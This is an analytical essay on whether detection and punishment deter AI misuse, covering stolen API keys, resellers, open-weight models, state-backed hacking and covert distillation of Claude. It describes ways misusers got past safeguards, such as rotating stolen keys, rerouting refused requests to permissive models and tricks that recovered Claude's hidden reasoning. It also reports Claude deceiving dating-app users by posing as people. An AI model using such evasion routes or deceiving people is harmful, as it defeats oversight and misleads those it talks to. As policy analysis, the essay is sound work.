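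Forgers already sell fake identity documents. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* describes a Ukrainian developer who ran an AI-driven website for making them. Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots and digital IDs when it checks a user's identity, which should stop the crudest fakes.

Attackers can avoid the check by stealing a verified customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, then used one for about three weeks to attack others. Anyone who traced that activity to the account would have found one of the extortionists' victims. Anthropic now makes members of its verification programme replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys for Defense Access. OpenAI's physical security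 keys serve a similar purpose, because a thief can't copy them from a distance.

A real identity and a good record don't guarantee good behavior either. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. Independent researchers who earn such rewards are among the people Anthropic invites to apply for Defense Access.

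### The cost to honest users

Vetting excludes some people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Anthropic's photo ID rule shuts out anyone who has only a digital ID or a temporary paper one. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's more permissive levels, however good their record. Only Daybreak Red loosens the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says that high demand is causing delays. Similarly, Borcan and colleagues found that the stricter exam in Romania widened the gap in scores between poor and better-off students.

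Mistakes are also hard to challenge. OpenAI tells applicants that its support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The company has admitted that it removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access because of a fault in its own process, and it asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

An honest researcher whose work resembles an attack may therefore avoid the most useful questions for fear of being flagged. Exams raise a similar worry. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) examines whether the fear of a false flag affects students' performance. Media reports of webcam systems wrongly flagging students, and of the anxiety this caused, prompted the study. Hylton and colleagues found that watched students finished their exams significantly faster, which could mean they cheated less or were nervous. Nobody knows how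 many security researchers avoid questions for fear of being flagged.

Companies can reduce this fear by asking questions before they punish. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* says that Anthropic may let some users flagged for possible fraud appeal by proving who they are, instead of banning them immediately. For users it has already vetted, a company could also ask for the contract authorizing a suspicious test. Unless the suspected attack is already under way, the company loses little by waiting a day for the answer, because it knows where to find these users.

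## What if nobody knows who the user is?

When a vetted user makes a suspicious request, the company can ask for an explanation. Someone using a false name or a stranger's account has little reason to answer. The company can still close the account, but that threat is weak if the user can easily get another one.

### The price of starting again

A misuser who expects no legal penalty compares the gain from misuse with the price of a new account and the working time lost in setting it up. Let g be the gain per day, L the number of days an account lasts before the company closes it, r the price of a replacement and d the days lost after each ban. On average the misuser makes

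(gL − r) / (L + d)

a day, and gives up when this falls below what other work would bring in.

Suppose a fraudster makes $100 a day with a chatbot and could make $60 a day without one. Replacing a banned account costs him $50 and takes half a day. If his accounts last ten days, he still makes about $90 a day, so the bans reduce his income by less than a tenth. To make him stop using the chatbot, the company would have to close each account within two days. That limit depends heavily on the price of an account and the time it takes to replace one.

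| How the fraudster replaces accounts | Price | Time lost | Longest an account can last if bans are to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up a new one after each ban | $50 | Half a day | 2 days |
| Keeps spare accounts ready | $50 | None | 30 hours |
| Keeps spares bought cheaply in bulk | $5 | None | 3 hours |
| Needs an account that is hard to obtain | $400 | Half a day | Nearly 11 days |

A company that has to find and close accounts within three hours is close to blocking requests as they arrive. The calculation also assumes the fraudster earns money gradually. Someone who needs a single exploit worth $2,000 can get it on the first day and lose a $50 account afterwards.

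Some banned operators return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that provided hidden access to Claude for researchers in countries the company doesn't serve. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

Spare accounts are useful only if the company can't tell that they belong together. Anthropic looks for signs that accounts share a network and tries to trace the whole network to one organisation, instead of banning accounts one by one. If the fraudster has 20 spares that cost $50 each and the company bans them all at once, he loses $1,000 and has to spend time rebuilding. The company can ban them all without learning his name, although it may also ban innocent people who use the same network.

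### Accounts that belong to someone else

A user can also conceal their identity by using a stolen account. Businesses that build software on Claude identify themselves to Anthropic with an access key, which works much like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use the model as that customer, and the customer gets the bill. Anthropic lists three benefits to the thief: the key can be resold, it provides computing power at someone else's expense, and it makes the thief's activity look like the owner's.

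Anthropic's September 2026 report describes two sets of attackers who exploited this. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it found, so they show what capable misusers can do but are little evidence of how common such theft is.

A French-speaking hacker with political motives attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker collected keys that companies had exposed by accident and switched between them, so the requests blended in with the owners' own. The hacker got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. One of them lost about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacker then published a search service where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement by name. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking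 campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

If a reviewer had flagged one of those keys and looked up the account, they would have found the name of a business with careless security. Closing the account would have interrupted the business's service, and the hacker would have lost one key out of a collection. The fraudster's calculation also doesn't apply very well here, because the hacker wasn't choosing between this and a job that paid $60 a day.

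Anthropic suspects that the extortionists who used a victim's key for three weeks were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. When they found AI keys inside a company they had broken into, they used them for their own work. They used one key to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit organisation. To someone who could see only the account, this would have looked like one company attacking three other organisations, or perhaps like the work of a dishonest employee.

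Owners can help detect a stolen key, because the thief's usage appears on their bill. Somewhat like an employer's wage report, a sudden jump in charges gives someone other than the offender a reason to notice. A thief can make the jump smaller by spreading the work over many keys. Even when the owner notices and cancels the key, the thief loses only access they weren't paying for.

### One account, a dozen customers

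Resellers hide users by putting several of them behind one account. Anthropic found an account with a randomly generated email address that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer, a scientist, had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the project focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic doesn't say that the scientist meant any harm.

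Software that looks for suspicious patterns across an account would have analyzed this customer's requests together with those of a dozen strangers. A customer could also split one project among several resellers, so that no single account contained all of it. The company can ban the reseller, but if 12 customers share a $60 replacement account, it costs $5 per customer. The customers may never learn that a ban interrupted their service, in which case the ban can't deter them.

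Anthropic linked the reseller to earlier misuse because the reseller's operator logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The link didn't identify any of the reseller's customers.

Buying access from resellers is also risky for the buyer. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but gave buyers a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A stranger's misuse could then appear to come from a buyer who only wanted a discount. Fear of theft might deter some misusers whom a ban would not, though nobody seems to have measured this.

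### The dating-app studio

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users paid for coins to keep talking. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make the video calls that Claude couldn't.

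The studio got its access through resellers and rotated among many accounts, most of which nominally belonged to the resellers' networks. A reviewer would also have had trouble seeing that anything was wrong, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app and the conversations didn't show the payments or the false advertising. In nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character.

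Anthropic eventually traced the operation to the studio and banned its employees' accounts along with the throwaway ones. It doesn't say how long the studio had been running by then. At the April rate, each extra week meant more than a million more messages, so a slow investigation would have hurt the people receiving them even though it found the studio.

### Where the developer sees nothing

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no account to lose. The developer receives no log of the requests, so it cannot detect misuse. The better open-weight models are, the more this undermines monitoring by other companies.

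Open-weight models are a few months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind by this measure. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

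The gap in hacking ability seems to be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have narrowed since. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

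An average gap in months can hide tasks that open-weight models can't do at all. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that in 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison managed it in 20 on average. A misuser who needs that level of skill has to use a monitored model or do without, so the threat of detection could reduce misuse there.

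But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. For a misuser, the relevant gap is between what a closed model will agree to do and what an open-weight model can do, which is smaller than the gap the testers measured. Open-weight models are already good enough for some serious attacks. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

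### How long detection can hold misuse back

These gaps limit how long monitoring can be effective. Suppose a scheme earns $2,000 a month and needs an ability that open-weight models will acquire in six months. Even if the closed model's provider catches everyone and the sanction is severe, monitoring prevents at most $12,000 of gains per misuser, because after six months the misuser can switch to a model that nobody monitors. For simple jobs such as writing scam letters, open-weight models caught up long ago, so monitoring closed models mostly moves the work to open ones. The Decoder reports that AISI calls the risk of misuse from open models "persistent and irreversible".

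Open-weight models are evidently not perfect substitutes for closed ones, though, since Anthropic describes an established market in stolen keys to closed models. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. The Decoder notes that open models are also much cheaper to run, which makes the continued demand for closed ones stronger evidence that criminals consider them better.

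Misusers can divide the work between Claude and other models. The platform whose operator came back within days added a feature that sent requests to another company's more permissive model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator presented the feature as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service but ran the finished system on local models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) points out that the ban therefore had no effect on the system once it was in use.

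Many users of the strongest open-weight models would have to rent servers, and the rental company would have a record of the customer and the payment. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, those parameters would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. The rental company normally has no reason to check what customers do with its servers, so its records are more likely to help the police after a crime than to reveal one.

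### Removing hacking material before release

A developer can't monitor how people use an open-weight model after publishing it, so the developer has to limit misuse beforehand. Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing cybersecurity material from both the text the model learned from and the exercises it practised on, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. This preventive control is built into the model, so it applies to every user, whether or not anyone knows who they are.

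The measured effect was modest. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% in Moonshot's own controlled test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the restrictions. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did better than Moonshot's previous one, so general progress between the two added more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

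One likely reason is that breaking software takes the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. Attackers can also try again. If failures were independent, a second attempt at each task would raise the success rate from 81% to about 96%. They probably aren't independent, because a model that lacks some knowledge on the first attempt still lacks it on the second, but an attacker can supply what's missing. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on hacking material. Moonshot's figures describe the model as published and don't measure what it would cost to undo the filtering.

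Even so, filtering makes attacks somewhat harder for people whom nobody will ever identify, which no threat of punishment could do. It also weakens the tool for honest users, such as an organisation checking its own software for flaws.

### Mistakes and arrests

Anonymous offenders also make mistakes, and the police can find them without help from an AI company. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, a French-speaking operator, exposed the address of a server, the credentials for several Telegram bots and the password to a proxy meant to hide the traffic. The operator also used a stolen key to keep developing an online shop for stolen card details. This linked the activity on an innocent company's account to a business that the operator ran under known aliases.

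Anthropic published the aliases and contacted the authorities. But an alias only gives investigators a lead, and Anthropic reports no arrest in this case or in the cases of the political hacker, the reseller and the dating-app studio.

The people police have traced left more direct clues, such as the New Jersey deepfake suspect's profile picture and the internet address of the man in Namyangju. Using more than 100 web-based models didn't protect James Strahler, because one of his victims went to the police. An investigation that starts from the harm works just as well against someone who uses an open-weight model.

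These cases are weak evidence about people who try harder to hide. None of the three men is known to have used a stolen key or a reseller, and unidentified offenders don't appear in the news. The cases show that some people who feel anonymous can be identified, but they fall well short of showing that the risk of being identified is high enough to deter misuse.

Offenders are more likely to make a mistake if they offend repeatedly. The anonymous fraudster in the earlier example had a 0.2% chance of punishment for each scam. Over 100 scams, his chance of being punished at least once is about 18%, so ordinary police work may well end some long criminal careers. But after 100 scams he would have taken in $200,000, and the sanction would cost him $60,000.

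Large crimes attract more police attention and longer sentences, but they also pay more. The group that attacked the thirty AI companies had earlier demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. Suppose one such demand in ten succeeds, so that the average gain is $150,000 at the lower figure. If the offenders consider a prison sentence as bad as losing $1 million, deterring them would require convicting them for 15% of their attacks. In Becker's formula, a longer sentence can make up for a lower conviction rate, but research on street crime suggests that adding years to long sentences deters little.

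Police have the best chance of identifying an anonymous user who has to deal with people who aren't anonymous. The dating-app studio could hide from Anthropic behind resellers, but it needed payment processors, publisher accounts with Apple and Google, and workers who could talk to investigators. Anthropic passed the publisher details to the app stores. The political hacker worked alone and had no paying customers, so investigators had fewer leads.

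## Can detection deter state-backed groups and foreign companies?

Investigators can often tell which government a hacking group works for, but they can rarely arrest its members, who usually live under that government's protection. So the threat of punishment has to deter the government itself, or a company that does business abroad. Before anyone used AI to break into computers, scholars were already arguing about whether it can.

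### Three views of cyber deterrence

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that people expect too much of cyber deterrence because they compare it with nuclear deterrence. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack, but most hostile acts online are more like ordinary crime, which governments deter only partly.

Nye also thought that punishment was one of four things that hold attackers back. Good defences can deter attackers by making success less likely, which is called denial. An attack can also hurt the attacker, which Nye calls entanglement. For example, blacking out the American power grid would damage China too, because its economy is so tied to America's. Entanglement does little to restrain a country like North Korea, which has few economic ties to the rest of the world. Finally, a government that breaks a widely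 shared norm may lose influence over other countries.

Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree. A government that wants to retaliate doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court, and it can use spies as well as computer forensics. The attacker never knows how well its deception has worked. The public is harder to convince. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many technical experts doubted it until a press leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks. The leak made the accusation more believable but exposed a valuable source. Early attributions can also be wrong. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

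Jon Lindsay argued in a 2015 paper that attribution becomes easier as the stakes rise, because larger operations leave more traces and victims of serious attacks spend more on finding the culprit. Nye quotes his conclusion that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

Suppose, for example, that stealing a company's designs is worth $1 million to a government. If there is a 10% chance that the victim's country identifies the thief and responds with sanctions costing $2 million, the expected cost is $200,000, so the theft is still worthwhile. Causing a blackout might be worth $50 million to the same government, but if there is a 90% chance of a response that costs it $1 billion, the expected cost is $900 million. The government therefore does best to keep its attacks below the level that provokes a serious response. Nye calls the area below that level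 the gray zone, and most known cases of state-backed AI misuse fall into it.

Attribution becomes harder when several governments are plausible suspects. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models a defender who sees only unreliable clues about who attacked. Suppose two governments attack equally often and the clues point to neither. If one triples its attacks, the chance that the other was responsible for any given attack falls from 50% to 25%. The second government then has less reason to fear retaliation, so it attacks more too.

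Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017), in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, reject Nye's starting point. They argue that deterrence succeeds when rivals don't act, but rivals online are in constant contact and always acting. In C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), Harknett adds that a defender can stop an attack but can't reduce the attacker's capacity to try again. He thinks American restraint encouraged attackers. He and Fischerkeller recommend persistent engagement, which means continually looking for weaknesses on both sides and acting on them before the rival does.

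Nye (2019) later called persistent engagement "a useful addition to the arsenal" and agreed that some attacks can't be deterred. The remaining disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Deterrence has plainly failed if the aim is to have no attacks, but if the aim is fewer or milder attacks, measuring success requires an estimate of what attacks would have happened without the threat.

### Charging people who won't stand trial

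*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) reports that American prosecutors have increasingly used criminal charges against state-linked hackers since 2014. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) counted 24 hacking and online influence cases against 93 foreign nationals from 2013 onwards. Some of these cases took years to prepare.

The charges had no obvious effect on the governments involved. In early 2019 the security firm CrowdStrike reported "no signs of diminishing" activity, according to Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019). Some governments promised restraint in public while expanding their espionage. The charges may still have deterred some hacking, since it might have grown even faster without them, but there was no large, visible fall.

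Becker's condition suggests why an individual officer might carry on after being indicted. Suppose prison would be as bad for him as losing $1 million, and the indictment creates a 0.1% chance that he is ever arrested abroad. The expected sanction is then $1,000. He also has to give up foreign holidays, but his employer still pays him and may even see the indictment as a sign of good work. Similarly, attacks in Russia did not clearly fall after the police raid on the booter Webstresser.

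Warnings to governments are no easier to assess. Nye recounts that President Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin in September 2016 about interfering in the American election, and that the administration sent Moscow another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking then seemed to slow. The administration said deterrence had worked, but critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals.

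Governments can impose economic sanctions on people whom their police can't arrest. In July 2025, Britain sanctioned 18 officers and three units of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, according to Chatham House. But freezing assets in Britain does little to an officer who has no money there. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, 2026) examines responses to proxies, groups that hack on a state's behalf, in Russia's war on Ukraine. These responses brought tactical successes but did not strategically weaken the attackers, and proxies often regrouped quickly after a disruption.

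Gonzalo Saiz of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, said sanctions shouldn't be expected to stop all hostile activity but can complicate operations and make them more expensive, according to Computer Weekly. Help Net Security's *Sanctions won't stop cyberattacks, but they can still "bite"* adds that RUSI's experts saw the best results from sanctions on the businesses that support hackers, such as hosting providers, technology suppliers and state-linked companies with customers around the world. These businesses need foreign banks and buyers, and sanctions can cut off their access to both. This matters for AI because some of the alleged misusers are large companies.

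### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best evidence that punishment can influence a government comes from China. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing companies' trade secrets. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration raised the possibility of economic sanctions, and that September Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. Before then, China had not accepted that commercial espionage was different from other espionage.

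The security firm FireEye examined 182 intrusions into American targets by 72 Chinese groups. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, FireEye counted more than 60 active operations aimed at economic secrets in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, and about two dozen around the time of the agreement. The number then fell to a handful.

About half of that fall came before anyone threatened sanctions. The 2014 indictment may have contributed to it, but China was also changing how it hacked. According to CFR's *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, a senior American official said attacks had become fewer but more focused. Stealthier attacks would be harder for FireEye to count. Fortune (2016) reported that hackers had broken into at least two more American firms that year and installed hidden ways to return, though FireEye saw no evidence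 that they had stolen data.

Some of the hacking probably moved elsewhere. China Digital Times (2016) reports that American intelligence officials thought much of it had shifted from the army to China's intelligence agencies, which could say they were collecting national security secrets. The distinction between national security secrets and commercial ones means little when the stolen file is a satellite design. CFR also cites a finding by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

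John Carlin, then a US assistant attorney general, compared the combination of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy to a giant "No trespassing" sign. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also describes former officials and security experts who doubted that American pressure deserved so much credit. The pressure probably had some effect, since Xi publicly accepted a distinction his government had long rejected, between stealing for companies and spying for the government. But the United States asked only that China stop stealing for its companies. China could still spy for its government, and it had valuable trade to protect. An AI company can supply evidence for a bargain like this, but only a government can threaten the sanctions or negotiate the terms.

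### State-backed groups that used Claude and ChatGPT

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same methods among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download free software, such as PentAGI, that reproduces much of the group's set-up. Anthropic's intervention may have hindered the original group, but exposure didn't stop other attackers from adopting its methods.

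The most extensive espionage case in the September 2026 report involved a Russian-speaking operator who used the name "JackPoterz". Anthropic's evidence matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests it wanted to spy on.

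Nye points out that a victim can punish an attacker without knowing who it is. If the victim publishes the attacker's code, everyone can block it, and an expensive tool becomes worthless. AI made the Russian group less vulnerable to this kind of exposure. The group had AI agents check whether security products could recognise its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it passed unnoticed.

Suppose a group's programmers used to need $200,000 worth of time to replace an exposed tool, and defenders exposed four tools a year. Exposure would cost the group $800,000 a year. If AI agents can replace a tool for $2,000, the annual cost drops to $8,000. Anthropic concludes that AI has, at least in theory, shifted the cost of this contest back to defenders.

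Published warnings often came too late even without such automation. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* examined malicious activity up to 150 days before and after the publication of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help defenders recognise an attacker. Most indicators pointed to resources that the attackers had already abandoned. One provider published its indicators 30 days after the attackers' activity had peaked.

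Anthropic says it disrupted the Russian operation but doesn't say whether the group came back. The group lost access to Claude for a time, after building it into almost every stage of its work. But public reporting had already linked the group to Russia, so being named again probably did it little harm.

Another operation in the report seems easier to deter. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and automated research into software flaws, with one workflow turning up more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. They also collected foreign military documents that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Students have careers to lose, and Anthropic says their hands-on break-ins were confined to victims in China, which gives the Chinese police a reason to act. But one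 of the students was already being interviewed for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, and an employer like that might see the operation as relevant experience.

Influence operations are more sensitive to exposure because they depend on the audience not knowing who is behind them. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that had used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the institute published academic work with false attributions and an index of national "sovereignty" that ranked Russia fourth. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian.

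The ban took away a tool for writing posts, but the rest of the operation could continue. The institute's website dated from February 2025, and OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had written its articles. Some of the associated Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI's public report probably did more damage than the ban, because editors and academics who look up the institute can now find out who was promoting it, although Telegram followers who never look it up won't notice any change.

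### Companies accused of copying Claude

AI developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. This is legitimate when the developer has permission. Anthropic alleges that seven Chinese companies have covertly distilled Claude since February 2026, when Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns. The companies mainly wanted the reasoning Claude writes out before answering, because training on it can improve a model at many kinds of task.

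Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts because the evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own logs. Three American security agencies made the same general charge in the week of Anthropic's report, accusing Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to copy American models, CyberScoop reported.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts |
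|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The other two companies allegedly relied on intermediaries. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax used a shell company to run a resale service that offered only American models.

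Alibaba lost little when Anthropic closed its first pool of accounts, since it quickly moved its traffic to a second. At $50 an account, as in the fraudster's case, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $250,000, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges. If each exchange were worth one cent to Alibaba, Anthropic would have to close the whole pool about six times in three months, or once a fortnight, for replacement costs to cancel out the gain. Each closure also interrupts the work, but a company with spare accounts can resume almost at once.

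### When Fable's safeguards got in the way

Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, Fable's preventive cyber safeguards spoiled the results until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those were less well protected.

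Blocking therefore kept Zhipu from getting what it wanted from Fable, whereas account bans had not stopped Alibaba from copying the models it targeted. But Zhipu moved much of its effort to other models. It got solutions to hacking problems mainly from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mostly to grade them. GLM-5.3 still became good enough to write working Firefox exploits, and nobody outside Zhipu can say how much better it would have been with Fable's help.

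A similar displacement happened when only some tax havens signed treaties. If both American companies had protected their models equally well, Zhipu would have had to accept poorer material or do more of the research itself.

Anthropic has also tried to make stolen answers less useful by having Claude summarise its internal reasoning, so that copiers don't get the full working. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly got around this by saving a coded reference that Claude returns with its answers, then asking Claude in a new session to convert it back into the full reasoning. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Even a success rate of one in a thousand would have produced about 12 working tricks. Denial of this kind needs repeated repairs, and in that respect the contest fits Fischerkeller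 and Harknett's description.

These companies are still easier to punish than intelligence officers because they have registered names, foreign customers and products to sell. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Customers who learn that their private data went to another company may leave, and Anthropic thinks the practice probably breaks privacy laws.

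The main weakness in deterring these groups is that a sanction may not follow detection. Suppose copying saves a company $100 million in research. Investigators have a 95% chance of identifying the company, but a government or court then has only a 20% chance of acting. The sanction would have to cost the company more than $526 million to deter it. If action were certain, about $105 million would be enough. Ecuador's tax authority had the same problem of uncertain sanctions with the firms it identified.

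### Why so little misuse appeared on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic says that only one case of misuse in its September report, a copying case, involved Fable or Mythos models. Its models were not equally exposed to misuse, so this is not strong evidence that the safeguards are strong.

The report covers nine months, from December 2025 to August 2026. Fable 5 came out in June and Anthropic temporarily suspended it soon afterwards, so the public had it for less than three of those months. Mythos was available only to selected organisations. If misuse cases began at a steady rate and half of all misusers would have chosen Fable once they could, at most one case in six would involve Fable. A report with ten cases would then have at least a 16% chance of including none that involved Fable, even if Fable's safeguards did nothing. Long investigations would make recent cases even less likely to appear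 in the report.

Differences in detection could bias the result in either direction. Anthropic stored all of Fable's traffic for 30 days, so it probably had a better chance of noticing misuse there than on models whose business customers could avoid storage, which makes the lack of Fable cases more meaningful. But a weaker model answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block, so an attacker who started on Fable might appear in the records as misusing the weaker model. The published cases are also a selection, so they don't show how often people misuse each model.

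Zhipu's change of plan is stronger evidence than the overall count. The same people tried Fable and then other models during one project, and they said they switched because the others had weaker safeguards. Differences in the models' release dates can't explain the switch. But this is only one case, and it shows the effect of blocking rather than the threat of being caught.

### The uses of exposure without deterrence

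*The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* (Friedman, 2026) argues that American sanctions and prosecutions deter hacking cumulatively, by making operations costlier, exposing the people behind them and restricting their networks. On this view, an indictment shouldn't be judged by whether hacking falls the following month. The argument is hard to test, because attacks could continue whether progress is slow or absent, but Friedman does identify benefits that don't depend on deterrence.

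Victims benefit first. For example, a drone manufacturer that learns who copied its mailboxes can change its passwords and warn its suppliers. General advice stays useful longer than a list of internet addresses. The Russian group can rewrite its malware overnight, but travellers who know that hotel Wi-Fi may be hostile can protect themselves against the next version too. Microsoft described this method of attack in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report.

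Exposure also helps governments decide whom to sanction, because an AI company's logs can reveal the hosting firms and resellers that an operation relies on. RUSI found that sanctions work better alongside indictments and shared intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment lists further purposes of charging foreign hackers, such as compensating victims and strengthening international norms, which have some value even if the hackers are never tried.

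Governments would struggle to collect some of this intelligence themselves. Moonshot was forwarding its customers' requests, so Anthropic saw a user it believes was linked to the Chinese army ask for an analysis of one person's movements based on footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek's traffic included working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic would have learned none of this if it had blocked the accounts on their first day. But each extra day of watching gave Moonshot about 30,000 more of Claude's answers, at the rate Anthropic observed.

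## When is the harm too great to leave to punishment afterwards?

An AI company can sometimes justify watching a misuser for another day to learn more, if all it loses is some copied answers. Doing the same with someone trying to make a virus deadlier would be reckless. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, studied the general question of when the law should stop a dangerous act in advance and when it should wait and punish.

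### Fences and fines

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each method costs to run. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) extends the comparison to criminal law, injunctions and taxes.

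Shavell's later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), explains the reasoning with two examples. If a town can rarely catch the people who pollute its reservoir, it should put up a fence, which also costs less than posting guards. To prevent bad driving, society would need a police officer in every car, so it punishes bad drivers instead.

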